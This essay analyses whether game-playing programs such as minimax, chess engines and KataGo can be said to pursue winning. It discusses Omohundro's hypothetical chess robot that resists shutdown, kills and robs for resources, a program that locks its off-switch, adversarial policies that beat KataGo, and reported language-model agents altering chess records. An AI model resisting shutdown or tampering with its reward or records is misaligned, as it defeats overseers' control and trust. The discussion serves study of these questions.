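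Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called 0 and 1, and has learned exactly how well each works. It now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure. Two models of the disease agree on every observation so far. Under the first, treatment 1 would help four in five of the new patients and treatment 0 only one in five. Under the second, treatment 0 would help four in five and treatment 1 two in five. The existing data show how people with naturally good blood pressure respond to treatment, but not how other people would respond if a drug improved theirs. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice.

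The paper gives conditions under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. Watching the agent in more environments makes this easier. But if the agent knows that some part of the environment has changed and the observer has no idea how, the observer can rule out nothing from past behaviour. For example, if someone tells a tic-tac-toe program that completing a row no longer has its usual result, but not what the new result is, square 3 could be the best or the worst move in the example position, depending on what the program assumes the new result to be.

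Most of these results assume that the observer knows the utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a goal related to, but different from, the intended one. Without an assumption about how closely the two goals are related, the observer can infer nothing about how the agent will behave in a new setting. Someone watching a trained game-playing network is in this position if they know neither its goal nor how it represents the game.

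### Telling rival goals apart in a game

For tic-tac-toe, we can count the goals that fit a move. Suppose an observer knows that the program uses minimax and tries the squares in numerical order, but doesn't know how it ranks a win, a draw and a loss. If results can rank equally, there are thirteen possible rankings. In the example position, ten of them lead to square 3, and the other three rank a win below both other results.

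Some of the ten are strange. A program that ranked a draw first, a win second and a loss last would still play 3. It assumes that O has the opposite preferences and so will avoid a draw, which O can always do. If X plays 7, 8 or 9, O wins on 6. If X plays 6, O can stay off square 3 until it is the only square left, and X then has to complete the top row. Since no move guarantees a draw, the program takes the win.

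If the program tried the squares from 9 down to 1 and still played 3, only three of the thirteen rankings would fit, and all three put a win strictly first. The move would then be much better evidence, because the program would have passed over four other squares to reach it. An experimenter who can't control the order could have the program break ties at random and watch it several times.

More positions would show the rest of the program's order of win, draw and loss, for example whether it blocks when it can't win. But ordinary play against a minimax program can never show more than that order. The changes below distinguish goals that share this order, or that treat winning the same way but differ in something else.

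| Rival goals | Change that separates them |
|---|---|
| A draw is almost as good as a win, or almost as bad as a loss | Add dice |
| Win, or win soon | Offer a quick win and a slow one |
| Win, or win by as much as possible | Offer certain wins by different margins |
| Win against this opponent, or get the best guaranteed result | Use a weak opponent |

(Reversing the win condition separates playing to win from playing to complete a row, as the fixed-target program showed.)

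The gamble in Amin and Singh's procedure can also distinguish between goals here. Suppose that if X takes square 3 in the example position, an umpire rolls a ten-sided die. X wins if it shows one of four chosen numbers and loses otherwise. Square 6 still leads to a draw. The program now needs to average over the die rolls, as expectiminimax does. With utilities of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, square 3 is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the program plays 6. With 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, as in many football leagues, square 3 is worth 1.2, so the program plays 3. Without the die, the two programs would make the same moves in every position. By changing the odds, an experimenter can find the probability of winning at which each program switches, which is one half for the first and one third for the second.

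Any such inference assumes that the program averages over the possible die rolls. If it instead treats the die as another opponent and plans for the worst roll, it will refuse every gamble that could end in a loss, even one with a 99% chance of winning. An observer who assumed that it was averaging would wrongly conclude that it valued a draw almost as highly as a win. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since the observer has mistaken a fact about the planner for a fact about the reward.

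The earlier position in which the program delayed its win, with X on 1 and 5 and O on 2 and 3, can test whether a program prefers faster wins. Playing 9 wins at once, while 4, 6 and 7 each force a win one turn later. A program whose utility falls slightly for each turn it has to wait will always play 9. The ordinary program plays 9 only about a quarter of the time if it breaks ties at random. If the ordinary program happened to try 9 first, one game could not distinguish it from the program that prefers faster wins.

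Amin and Singh would say that a program with a discount factor below 1 has the same reward as the ordinary program, because they count the discount factor as part of the environment. Someone could reasonably call winning soon a different goal, or the same goal with later wins discounted. Either way, winning soon predicts move 9, while "win" alone predicts any of four moves.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was ahead, it would often give up points to make the win safer. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, adds to its utility a smaller term that increases with its lead. The two goals usually lead to similar moves, because a large lead is also a safe one. The moves can differ near the end of a game, when several options are certain to win but by different amounts. A program with no score term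 rates those options equally, but adding even a tiny one makes it favour the largest win.

A choice between a safe move and a risky one shows how much the margin matters. Suppose the safe move wins by 1 point for certain, while the risky one has a 95% chance of winning by 30 points and a 5% chance of losing by 1. A program that scores ±1 for the result and adds 0.01 for each point of its lead values the safe move at 1.01 and the risky one at about 1.18, so it takes the risk. If it adds only 0.001 per point, the values are about 1.00 and 0.93, and it plays safe. The first program will sometimes accept a higher chance of losing in order to win by more, while the second uses the margin mainly to choose between moves that are about equally likely to win.

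Minimax rates all nine openings equally, although a corner leaves O seven losing replies and the centre or a side leaves only four. A minimax program that tries square 1, a corner, first therefore picks the opening that gives a weak opponent the most ways to lose, but only because of its search order. If it tried square 5 first, it would open in the centre, however many weak opponents it met. A program that preferred the opening with the most losing replies would choose a corner whichever square it tried first.

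A minimax program can also throw away its chances in a lost position. Suppose X mistakenly plays 8 in the example position and O replies on 3.

```
 X | X | O
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | X | 9
```

X can't block both of O's threats, so all three moves are worth −1. A program that tries the squares from 9 down will play 9, which leaves O only squares 6 and 7, and either one completes a row for O. If X had played 6 or 7, O could have taken 9 by mistake, and the game would have been a draw. An O who moved at random would have made that mistake half the time.

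Neither "it is trying to win" nor "it is trying not to lose" predicts the choice of 9. "It is trying to get the best guaranteed result" at least allows it, because no move guaranteed anything better than a loss. A plain minimax program would play the same way even after O had blundered a thousand times. This makes it hard to keep the first description by adding that the program believes O never makes mistakes, because a belief ought to respond to evidence. A program that estimated O's replies from past games would start to set traps, even with the same coded utility.

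## Does a program that cannot search to the end still pursue winning?

For most of a game, a chess program can't search to the end and relies on an evaluation function, which is often little more than a count of the pieces. The program may then be playing to win, or only to have more pieces a few moves from now.

### What a program maximises when it stops early

Chess programs have to stop searching long before the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and three moves by each side give about a billion. A machine that scored one position every microsecond would need more than 16 minutes per move to search that far.

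Stopping early does no harm if the score is exact. In the game of Nim, players take matches from piles, and simple arithmetic on the sizes of the piles shows who is winning. A machine that does this arithmetic can play perfectly while looking only one move ahead. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, so Shannon proposed an approximate one:

```
total(side) = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks
              + 3 × (bishops + knights) + 1 × pawns
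              − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves

eval = total(White) − total(Black)
```

Shannon counted three kinds of weak pawn and defined a side's mobility as its number of legal moves. He offered the formula only as an illustration, said it needed many more terms, and warned that chess principles of this kind hold only statistically.

The search now uses two different functions. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, give a formula that keeps them apart. In the notation used earlier, with d for the number of half-moves still to search (a half-move is one move by one player), it is:

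```
V(s, d) = u(s)                                if the game is over at s
V(s, d) = eval(s)                             if d = 0 and the game is not over
V(s, d) = max over moves a of V(s+a, d − 1)   if the program is to move
V(s, d) = min over moves a of V(s+a, d − 1)   if the opponent is to move
```

Only the coded utility, u(s), depends on who has won. In the opening, a short search reaches few or no finished games, so nearly every number it compares comes from the evaluation function. If someone swapped the utilities of a win (+1) and a loss (−1), the program would usually play the same first few moves.

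Shannon's formula has no separate term for the game's result. He included checkmate "artificially" by making the king worth 200, more than all the other pieces combined. A program using this formula will therefore give up its queen to force checkmate if its search reaches the checkmate.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, traces this division of labour from the papers of Alan Turing and Shannon to programs that learn their own evaluation functions from the rules alone. One such program, AlphaZero, replaces the piece count with a neural network's forecast of the result, but its search still stops long before the end of most games.

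### The doomed bishop

Stopping a search early produces a characteristic mistake, which Hans Berliner named the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traces it to the way the evaluation function interacts with the rule for ending the search. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes a position in which a black pawn attacks White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, another pawn advances and traps it. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* says that any human player can see immediately that the bishop is lost.

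Suppose a program looks three half-moves ahead and then checks only for captures. If the bishop retreats at once, Black's pawn traps it within those three half-moves, so the program finds the capture and scores the line as −3.

But White can first push a pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search reaches its limit. No capture now wins the bishop, and the program doesn't consider the black pawn advance that will trap it, because that move isn't a capture. So it scores this line as −1 and pushes the pawn.

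On its next turn, the program still finds that it will lose the bishop, which would bring its losses to 4. Berliner expected it to then give up a rook for a bishop. This exchange loses another 2 by Shannon's values and again delays the loss of the first bishop beyond the depth of its search.

| What White does | Score at the search limit | Score once the bishop is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Retreats the bishop at once | −3 | −3 |
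| Gives up a pawn first | −1 | −4 |
| Then gives up a rook for a bishop as well | −3 | −6 |

Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until a game they were winning easily became hopeless.

The opposite mistake is to take a gain too soon. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it immediately wins a knight for the pawn, a gain of 2. Two quiet bishop moves would instead guarantee a new queen, a gain of 8. But the promotion would come after the third half-move, so the program pushes the pawn.

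### A different goal or a mistaken belief?

One explanation of the lost bishop is that the program's goal is to have the highest evaluation three half-moves from now, not to win, and that it pursues this goal perfectly. This explanation predicts the pawn push, whereas the assumption that the program is trying to win predicts a better move.

Berliner gives an example that fits this explanation even better. In a king-and-pawn endgame, White can win by walking the king around to attack undefended black pawns. The programs of the time would move the king to the centre instead, because their evaluation functions gave points for a central king. Once it was there, they had no more points to gain and would have to move it away again. One would expect this from a program that aimed to centralise its king but had no plan for using it there.

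The other explanation is that the program is pursuing a win but is wrong about the position. Berliner described it this way, writing that the program believes something exists when it doesn't. There is good reason to agree with him about the bishop. If White really could save it for a pawn, a player who cared only about winning would be right to give up the pawn, so the program's mistake is about what Black can do next.

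The program also doesn't stick to the goal that the first explanation gives it. It pushed the pawn to get a score of −1 after its next move. It could get that score by retreating the bishop, but its search now reaches two half-moves further into the game, so it finds the trap and gives up a rook instead. One can say that its goal is always the best score three half-moves from the current position. This predicts every move correctly, but it is a strange goal, because the target moves ahead with every move and the program never reaches it.

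How natural it is to say that a program has a mistaken belief depends on its evaluation function. AlphaZero's evaluation is a forecast, which can be wrong, whereas a piece count is not obviously a forecast. Shannon did treat it as one, and suggested adjusting the coefficients to give the greatest percentage of wins. But the programs he described could not make this adjustment themselves, and he called their inability to learn from mistakes their chief weakness. With a hand-written evaluation function, the false belief may therefore be the designer's, for example that a central king is always an advantage.

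An experimenter can't tell which of the two explanations is right by watching one program search to one fixed depth. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating the goal from the planner, and the experimenter has to change something to solve it.

### Three ways to tell them apart

The most direct test is to let the program search further. If it is pursuing a win and is limited only by search depth, its play should improve. In the bishop position, a program that searches far enough ahead will compare −3 with −4 and keep its pawn.

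However, this improvement is limited evidence that the program pursues winning, because a program that pursued only material would also keep its pawn. The test needs a position where the winning move differs from the move that scores best on the evaluation function. The tic-tac-toe example provides one if square 3 is closed, as in the earlier test of changed moves.

```
 X | X | -
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
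---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

X has to play 6, because otherwise O wins there. Two hypothetical programs share a crude evaluation function, which counts X's marks in the bottom row and subtracts O's. The count has some basis, because the bottom row is the only line X can still complete. The first program also has a coded utility, which scores a finished game as +100 for a win, 0 for a draw and −100 for a loss. The second has no coded utility and applies the bottom-row count to finished games too. Both try the squares in numerical order.

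| Half-moves searched | Program with a coded utility | Program with only the row count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, loses | 7, loses |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 6, draws | 7, loses |

With a search of one half-move, both programs score 7 as +1 and 6 as 0, so nobody could tell them apart. With a search of two, the first program finds O's reply on 6 and blocks it. The second finds the same reply but doesn't block it, because a mark on 6 isn't in the bottom row and so doesn't affect its score. Searching to the end of the game doesn't make the second program any better at tic-tac-toe. It then scores 7 as +1 and 6 as −1, so it favours the losing move by a wider margin than before.

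When it searched only one half-move ahead, the first program lacked the ability to win or draw, while the second lacked the goal. Searching deeper does not change which endings a program counts as good. It is more like giving a person longer to think, and many programs receive their thinking time as an input. A longer search therefore does not make a different program in the way that rewriting the fixed-target program's test for winning does.

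A second test replaces the evaluation function and leaves the coded utility alone. Suppose we reverse the row count, so that X's marks in the bottom row now count against X. With a search of one half-move, both programs switch to 6. With a search to the end of the game, the first program plays 6 under either version because it no longer uses the evaluation function. The second switches from 7 to 6, which happens to be the correct move. The change in its move is better evidence about its goal than the quality of the new move.

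Shannon pointed out that changing a chess program's coefficients changes its style. A high penalty for weak positions, for instance, produces a positional player. That is compatible with a constant goal, since people who want to win also have styles. A more drastic change makes it harder to explain the program's bad moves as mistaken beliefs about how to win. If every piece had a negative value but the coded utility stayed the same, the program would give its pieces away until a checkmate came within its search, and then it would give checkmate. Nothing in the program connects the queen's value with winning, so there is little reason to say it believes that giving away a queen helps it win. It is more accurate to say that such a program takes a win when it finds one and otherwise doesn't play towards winning.

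### Supplying the exact results

In chess, no practical search goes far enough to complete the first test. Berliner thought it fairly easy to construct an example like the doomed bishop for any search depth. The programmer Richard Greenblatt had invented a remedy that follows the preferred line for two more half-moves, but it exposes only threats that take one move to carry out. The third test therefore supplies exact results for endgames that people have already solved.

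Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, ran a version of this test with king and rook against king. They used a database that gave the number of moves to checkmate with best play for each of 28,056 positions. With this database, White can play perfectly without searching. They added random errors of various sizes to the numbers, let White search up to 32 half-moves ahead using the corrupted values, and played out all 25,233 winning positions against a perfect defender.

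Even without a search, White played almost perfectly when the errors had a standard deviation of a quarter of a move. With moderate errors, a deeper search improved White's play until the improvement levelled off. With a standard deviation of 5 or 20 moves, White could not give checkmate within the 50 moves allowed. The search procedure was the same every time, and how well White played depended on how accurate the numbers were. This supports describing the weaker versions as less able rather than as pursuing a different goal.

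But the experiment also exposes a problem with the test. The program could recognise stalemate and the loss of its rook, but not checkmate, so only the numbers in the database connected it with winning. When those numbers are mostly noise, as they are with errors of 20 moves, it is hard to say in what sense the program is still trying to win. Correcting the numbers makes it win, but the same correction would give any program that goal. If we supplied exact results to the program that only counts the bottom row, it too would play 6, because we would have overwritten its objective. The test is fair only when the program has its own definition of winning and could in principle have worked out the supplied values from that definition with a longer search.

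A program can also fail to win from a winning position when all its values are correct. Suppose the database records only whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. With king and rook against king, nearly every sensible move keeps the win, so the program rates these moves equally and can move its rook back and forth until the game is drawn. The chess programmer H. G. Muller describes a similar problem in *Why minimax is fundamentally flawed* (Muller), in which a program keeps postponing a gain because it can always have it later. His solution is to prefer the quickest route to the gain. Storing the number of moves to checkmate in the database has the same effect.

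### When looking further makes play worse

The test of searching further assumes that more search means better play. Around 1980, two researchers independently found that this isn't always true. D. F. Beal built a simple mathematical model to explain why minimax works, and found that the values minimax passed up the tree were slightly less reliable than the evaluation function's own estimates. Sadikov and colleagues quote him as calling the result "disappointing."

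Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a stronger result for an infinite family of artificial games. At every position where the choice matters, m moves are correct and n are mistakes, so a player choosing at random would be right with probability m/(m + n). For almost every evaluation function, and all but finitely many values of m and n, the probability that minimax chooses correctly approaches this same number as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. The available moves increasingly receive equal values, so the program has to pick one at random.

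Zuckerman and colleagues calculate how the errors can grow. Suppose every position is a win or a loss, each player chooses between two moves on each turn, and the evaluation function is wrong with probability e, independently for each position. The program can either evaluate a position directly or look one half-move further and take the better of the two scores.

| Moves available | Probability of error after looking further | With e = 0.1 |
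|---|---|---|
| Both win | e² | 0.01 |
| One wins, one loses | e(1 − e) | 0.09 |
| Both lose | 1 − (1 − e)² | 0.19 |

Evaluating directly gives an error of 0.1. Looking further greatly reduces the error when both moves win, because the program misjudges the position only if both estimates are wrong. When both moves lose, a single mistake is enough to make the position look like a win, so the error nearly doubles. The choice between two losing moves doesn't matter in itself, but the wrong value passes up the tree and may lead the program to enter that position in the first place.

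Nau noted that chess and checkers did not seem to have this problem, and researchers have disagreed about why. The usual explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, unlike those in the models. The computer scientist Judea Pearl doubted that this similarity was strong enough in chess, and pointed instead to traps that end a game early and give the search some reliable values. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) offers an explanation that relies on neither. Each move changes a position's value by only a limited amount, so positions close to an even one are also nearly even, while many positions further on are clearly won or lost. An evaluation function seldom scores a clear win as a loss, so it makes fewer serious errors deeper in the tree. This reduction is enough to outweigh the growth of errors as values are passed back up the tree.

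The rook endgame has both similar neighbours and plenty of traps, yet deeper search generally did not make White's values more accurate, and often made them less so. Sadikov and colleagues found that minimax had made the values too optimistic. Suppose two moves would each lead to checkmate in 5, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. White takes the lower estimate, which is 4 three times out of four, so the result averages 4.5 instead of 5. This bias affects all of White's options about equally and mostly leaves their order unchanged, so White still chose better moves with deeper search. If the values are the program's beliefs, a deeper search could make its beliefs less accurate and its play better at the same time.

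The problem also occurs in real games. Zuckerman and colleagues review evidence that between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in chess endgame databases are pathological, meaning that searching one level deeper from them leads to worse decisions. In the African game of Kalah, the problem occurs throughout the game when players have enough moves to choose from.

A program that plays worse after searching further may still be pursuing a win. An experimenter should test many positions and, where possible, extend the search to the end of the game. With a complete search, a program that scores only results has to choose a move with the best guaranteed result, while the program that counts the bottom row still loses. Formal measures of goal pursuit must also correct for ability.

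### The queen that comes out early

Some aims help predict a chess program's play even though nobody wrote them into the code. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, discusses an example from Dennett in which a programmer says of a chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description helps predict the program's moves, but no part of the program represents getting a queen out or earliness.

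The philosopher Robert Cummins suggested how this could happen. Suppose a program prefers aggressive moves and prefers to make them with its less valuable pieces. Early in the game, those pieces have few aggressive moves, so the program tends to use its more valuable pieces, including the queen.

Shannon's formula can produce the same habit even more simply, though its only term specific to queens is their material value. After White and Black have each moved their king's pawn two squares, White could bring out a knight with Nf3, a standard move, or the queen with Qh5. Neither move changes the count of pieces or weak pawns, so the scores differ only in mobility, which the formula values at 0.1 points per available move. After Qh5, White has 39 possible moves and Black has 26, for a score of +1.3. After Nf3, White has 27 and Black has 29, for a score of −0.2. A program looking one half-move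 ahead therefore rates the queen move higher by a pawn and a half.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor would deny that this program has any attitude to its queen that explains its moves. He held that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only when they are internal states that represent something and help cause that behaviour. Chandler prefers to say that the program has a *tacit* desire to get its queen out. On his account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its features has the function of bringing it about and no internal state specifies that outcome. He assumes that the program was designed to bring its queen out early. If the habit is instead an accidental result of the mobility term, it has no such function, and the program has no tacit desire by his definition. An opponent who expected the queen to come out early would predict the program's moves equally well in either case.

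In the opening, that opponent would do better than one who assumed only that the program wanted to win, because that assumption gives no reason to expect Qh5. This is a problem for anyone who defines a program's goal as whatever best predicts its next move, because the goal would then change between stages of the game. Changing the evaluation function shows why the two aims are different. If the mobility coefficient is 0, Qh5 and Nf3 score the same one half-move ahead, so the program has no reason to prefer Qh5, but it will still give up its queen for any checkmate it can find.

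## Is the goal about the real game or about the program's model of it?

Someone enters the position into a minimax program, the program searches through copies of it in memory, and a person or a robot arm makes the chosen move on the board. "It tries to win" could therefore mean that the program tries to bring about a win in the match being played. It could also mean only that the program picks the move with the highest value in its game model, which is its internal representation of positions, legal moves and results. Both interpretations fit the choice of square 3 in the example position, because it completes a row both in the model and on paper.

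A goal about the real game and a goal about the program's model of it can differ when the model leaves out part of the world or gets it wrong. The rule-reading program handled reversed tic-tac-toe because someone corrected its model by giving it the new rules. It is less clear what to say about things that no one can enter into the model, such as the plug in the wall.

### Omohundro's chess robot

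In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made famous the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. He claimed that such a robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. It would also try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

A later essay, Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), sets out the argument in steps. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which someone unplugs it scores very low, and the robot looks for ways to prevent that. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it will seek to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, since money would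 pay for chess books and tutors. It would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The argument that a chess robot would resist being unplugged requires more than a goal of winning. The robot's utility has to cover future games, whereas a minimax program's coded utility scores only one game. The robot's model has to include the robot itself, the plug and the person reaching for it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) shows the need for such a model by including the condition that "being turned off means that you play no chess". The robot also needs some action that affects the plug.

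Suppose we add a switch to tic-tac-toe. On any of its turns, O may switch off X's machine instead of marking a square, and the rules count this as a loss for X. X may use one of its turns to lock the switch. On an empty board, any ordinary move by X is worth −1, because O can reply by switching the machine off. Locking the switch is worth 0, because O then moves first in an ordinary game, which is a draw with correct play. So the minimax program begins by locking the switch.

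The program's utility function still gives numbers only to wins, draws and losses, and its search is unchanged, so Omohundro is right that resistance to being switched off can follow from an ordinary goal. But it follows only if being switched off leads to a bad result. If the rules gave X a win whenever its machine was off, and let X turn the machine off, the program would do so on its first move.

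### Why chess programs leave the plug alone

In the discussion under Shah's essay on coherence arguments, one commenter objected that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without anyone seeing one shut down other programs on its computer to get more resources. The commenter thought a theory that couldn't explain this didn't sound very useful. Another replied that perhaps nobody had run the programs for long enough. When asked whether IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have behaved this way with more time, the second commenter thought it wouldn't have, because it probably didn't learn.

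The answer is clearer for the tic-tac-toe program. It already searches every continuation to the end, so more time or memory would not help it find anything new, and none of those continuations involves a plug. The same would be true of a chess program with unlimited computing power. A third commenter attributed this to programmers having hard-coded an imaginary chess universe, in which winning has an exact definition. They could not do the same for a goal such as maximising the number of diamonds in the physical universe.

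*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project in Utrecht, argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so a chess program can't, even in principle, pursue its goal by steps outside chess. The post also argues that replying that someone could extend the search space begs the question. It gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and argues that people who teach it chess should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

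This is correct about chess programs as people build them. The lockable switch was an extension of this kind, because I had to add both the switch and the lock to the legal moves to get my example.

But the extension changed neither the utility function nor the search. An ordinary chess program is therefore harmless because its model contains so little, not because of its goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal, and its prediction is about powerful systems that learn and improve themselves. Calling such a system a "chess robot" wrongly suggests that the prediction covered the chess programs people already had.

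### A search program that gains memory by accident

A further commenter under Shah's essay proposed a way for a search program to shut down other programs although its model contains only positions and moves. The case concerns a program like AlphaZero, whose learned evaluation guides its search:

1. The search stores the positions it examines, and its programmer has forgotten to set a working limit on memory.
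2. When the computer runs out of memory, the operating system shuts down some program to free space. It may choose a different program from the one that used the memory up.
3. The search then has more memory, examines more positions and wins more often.
4. Training reinforces whatever led to the wins, so the network learns to search very widely early in the game, until the memory runs out, and more deeply afterwards.

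The commenter admitted that AlphaZero's training might not pick up this benefit, and thought it more likely in variants where the network directly controls how the search expands. An evolved tic-tac-toe program had set a precedent by learning to make the board so large that competing programs crashed. Another participant replied that the story depends on details of memory management and a programmer could prevent it by capping the memory.

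If this happened, it would show that a program's behaviour can come to depend on things its game model leaves out. Training responds to the games the program actually wins, and which games it wins depends on the whole computer. This would be a good reason not to assume that a program is harmless just because its legal moves are harmless.

The program's habit of searching widely would not show that it wants memory or knows that other programs exist. An experimenter could check by moving the trained program to a computer with plenty of memory and nothing else running. A program that searched widely in order to free memory would stop, since there would be none to free. The one in the story would keep searching widely, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The case also differs from Omohundro's argument, because this program finds a useful habit by chance, while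 Omohundro's robot works out from its goal that it needs resources.

### Three tests outside the model

In the first test, the program receives an incorrect board. In the example position, O holds squares 4 and 5. Suppose the person entering the position mistakenly puts the O from square 4 on square 3.

```
 Real board          Reported board

 X | X | 3            X | X | O
---+---+---          ---+---+---
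 O | O | 6            4 | O | 6
---+---+---          ---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9            7 | 8 | 9
```

On the reported board, O threatens to complete a diagonal by playing 7, so the program plays 7, which would lead to a draw. On the real board, the program has passed up a win on 3, and O wins by playing 6.

This mistake alone doesn't count against the claim that the program was trying to win the real match, because a person with bad eyesight could make it too. But someone who cares about the real match has a reason to look again if the report might be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this error, and the program can request a second reading. Playing 7 immediately is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. Checking first is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = +0.1, because the program can then play 3 if the report was wrong. A program that calculated this would check first. The minimax program can't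 calculate it, because its model contains only one board and doesn't distinguish the board from the report.

The second test is an offer to switch the program off. If an operator announced that the machine would be scrapped after the next move, the program would play 3 as usual. This is poor evidence that the program is indifferent to being switched off, because it never received the announcement. The version with a lockable switch is more informative because the program can represent the offer and its result.

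In the third test, the referee scores the game by a rule that the program's positions can't express, such as giving the game to whichever player has used less time. The rule-reading program accepts new scores for finished boards, but its boards don't record time, so it completes the top row and may lose the match. We can conclude that it wasn't trying to be declared the winner. It's harder to say whether it was trying to win, because many people would reply that it did win and the referee was wrong. The test has no clear result until someone decides which rule defines a win.

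### Who won the KataGo games?

Go players had this argument about real games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, specifically to beat David Wu's KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when that network played without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo had. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It takes one corner and leaves stones scattered in the much larger area that KataGo surrounds. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game.

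The result depends on what happens to the scattered stones. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, which were designed so that a computer can score a game automatically, a player scores their own stones plus any empty area that touches no enemy stones.

| Scoring rule | The adversary's scattered stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human play | The players agree that they are dead and remove them | KataGo |
| Tromp–Taylor | They stay, so the area around them counts for nobody | Adversary |
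| Tromp–Taylor as modified for KataGo's training | They stay, unless the stones surrounding them could never be captured | Adversary |

Critics objected to the result in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One, who had played Go since childhood, compared it to declaring that five in a row wins and then beating KataGo under that rule. Another thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing as its human users would want, even when that meant losing under a technical rule.

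Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. Its network receives the rules as an input. KataGo also has an option that makes it more likely to pass when a game looks nearly over, as people do, but the researchers had turned this off. KataGo still loses under the modification in the last row of the table, because the stones around its area could still be captured. Two commenters who had blamed a mismatch between the rules withdrew the claim when they realised this.

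Letting KataGo search further, the test from the previous section, gives better evidence about its goal than the wording of the rules does. When KataGo looked at just 8 positions per move, the adversary still won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% if it did not. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives the trick's limit as around 8 positions per move. Wu apparently found the trick even weaker. According to a forum participant who quoted him from a chat server, he confirmed that the network alone was vulnerable, but could not get KataGo to pass in the published positions with even a tiny amount of search.

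With more search, KataGo stopped passing because the search reached the two passes that end the game and scored the result by the configured rule. Passing wins by human rules, so more search would not have made KataGo stop if it had been playing to win by those rules. KataGo with search was therefore playing to win under the configured rule, and the network's initial evaluation of the position was wrong.

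The network's goal is harder to identify when it plays without search. One of the paper's authors wrote on the forum that training had taught KataGo to avoid this failure. A commenter replied that such positions may have been too rare in training to teach it anything, and that ignoring them is a bug or a feature "depending on what you think KataGo is really trying to ...". Changing only the rules input could partly settle the question. If the network passed just as readily whether or not the rules removed dead stones, its passing would not depend on whether passing wins.

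The researchers also tried forbidding KataGo to pass until passing can no longer affect the result. This repair changes its legal moves without changing its goal, and it can backfire. In one position where neither player can safely move, KataGo without the repair passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the repair, it has to move, loses its stones, and loses the game by 25.5 points.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired version, exposed a weakness unrelated to scoring. It captured a large ring of KataGo's stones, and allowing this was clearly a blunder whichever rules KataGo was following. The adversary won 72% of its games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

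The referee's rule matched the one in KataGo's game model in all of these games. The two would differ if KataGo searched under Tromp–Taylor rules while the referee used Japanese ones. KataGo might then play inside its own area to capture dead stones, losing a point for each of these moves its opponent didn't answer. It could play perfectly according to its model and still lose a close game.

### Winning and recording a win

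A program with a richer model could also get a good result by changing the record of the game. Tom Everitt and colleagues study this problem under the name of reward tampering, which means getting a high reward by interfering with whatever produces or reports it. The formal distinction is between two ways of scoring an action. Write P(h | a) for the probability, according to the program's model, that action a leads to outcome h. A program that maximises a utility over modelled states uses

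```
value(a) = sum over outcomes h of P(h | a) × U(final board in h)
```

while a program that maximises a recorded score uses

```
value(a) = sum over outcomes h of P(h | a) × (score recorded in h)
```

The two formulas give the same values as long as the record is always accurate. In the example position with square 3 closed, X's best move is 6, which draws. Suppose X can also take an action that uses up its turn and permanently enters a win for X on the scoresheet. The first program rates this action at −1 because O would reply on 6 and complete a row, so it plays 6 instead. The second program rates the action at +1, so it enters the win on the scoresheet.

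An ordinary tic-tac-toe program applies its utility function to boards it has worked out itself, and its model contains no scoresheet to alter. By contrast, Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language-model agents told to win at chess had altered the game's record instead of playing better.

Omohundro discussed a version of this problem in his talk. A chess robot will have some register that counts its wins, and if its utility is the number in the register, it can increase the number directly. He said that the problem disappears if designers define the utility by what they want to happen in the world. This works only if the program's model represents the board and the camera's image of it as separate things, because a program can apply its utility function only to what its model predicts. If the model predicts only camera images, a picture of a winning board held in front of the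 lens is as good as a win.

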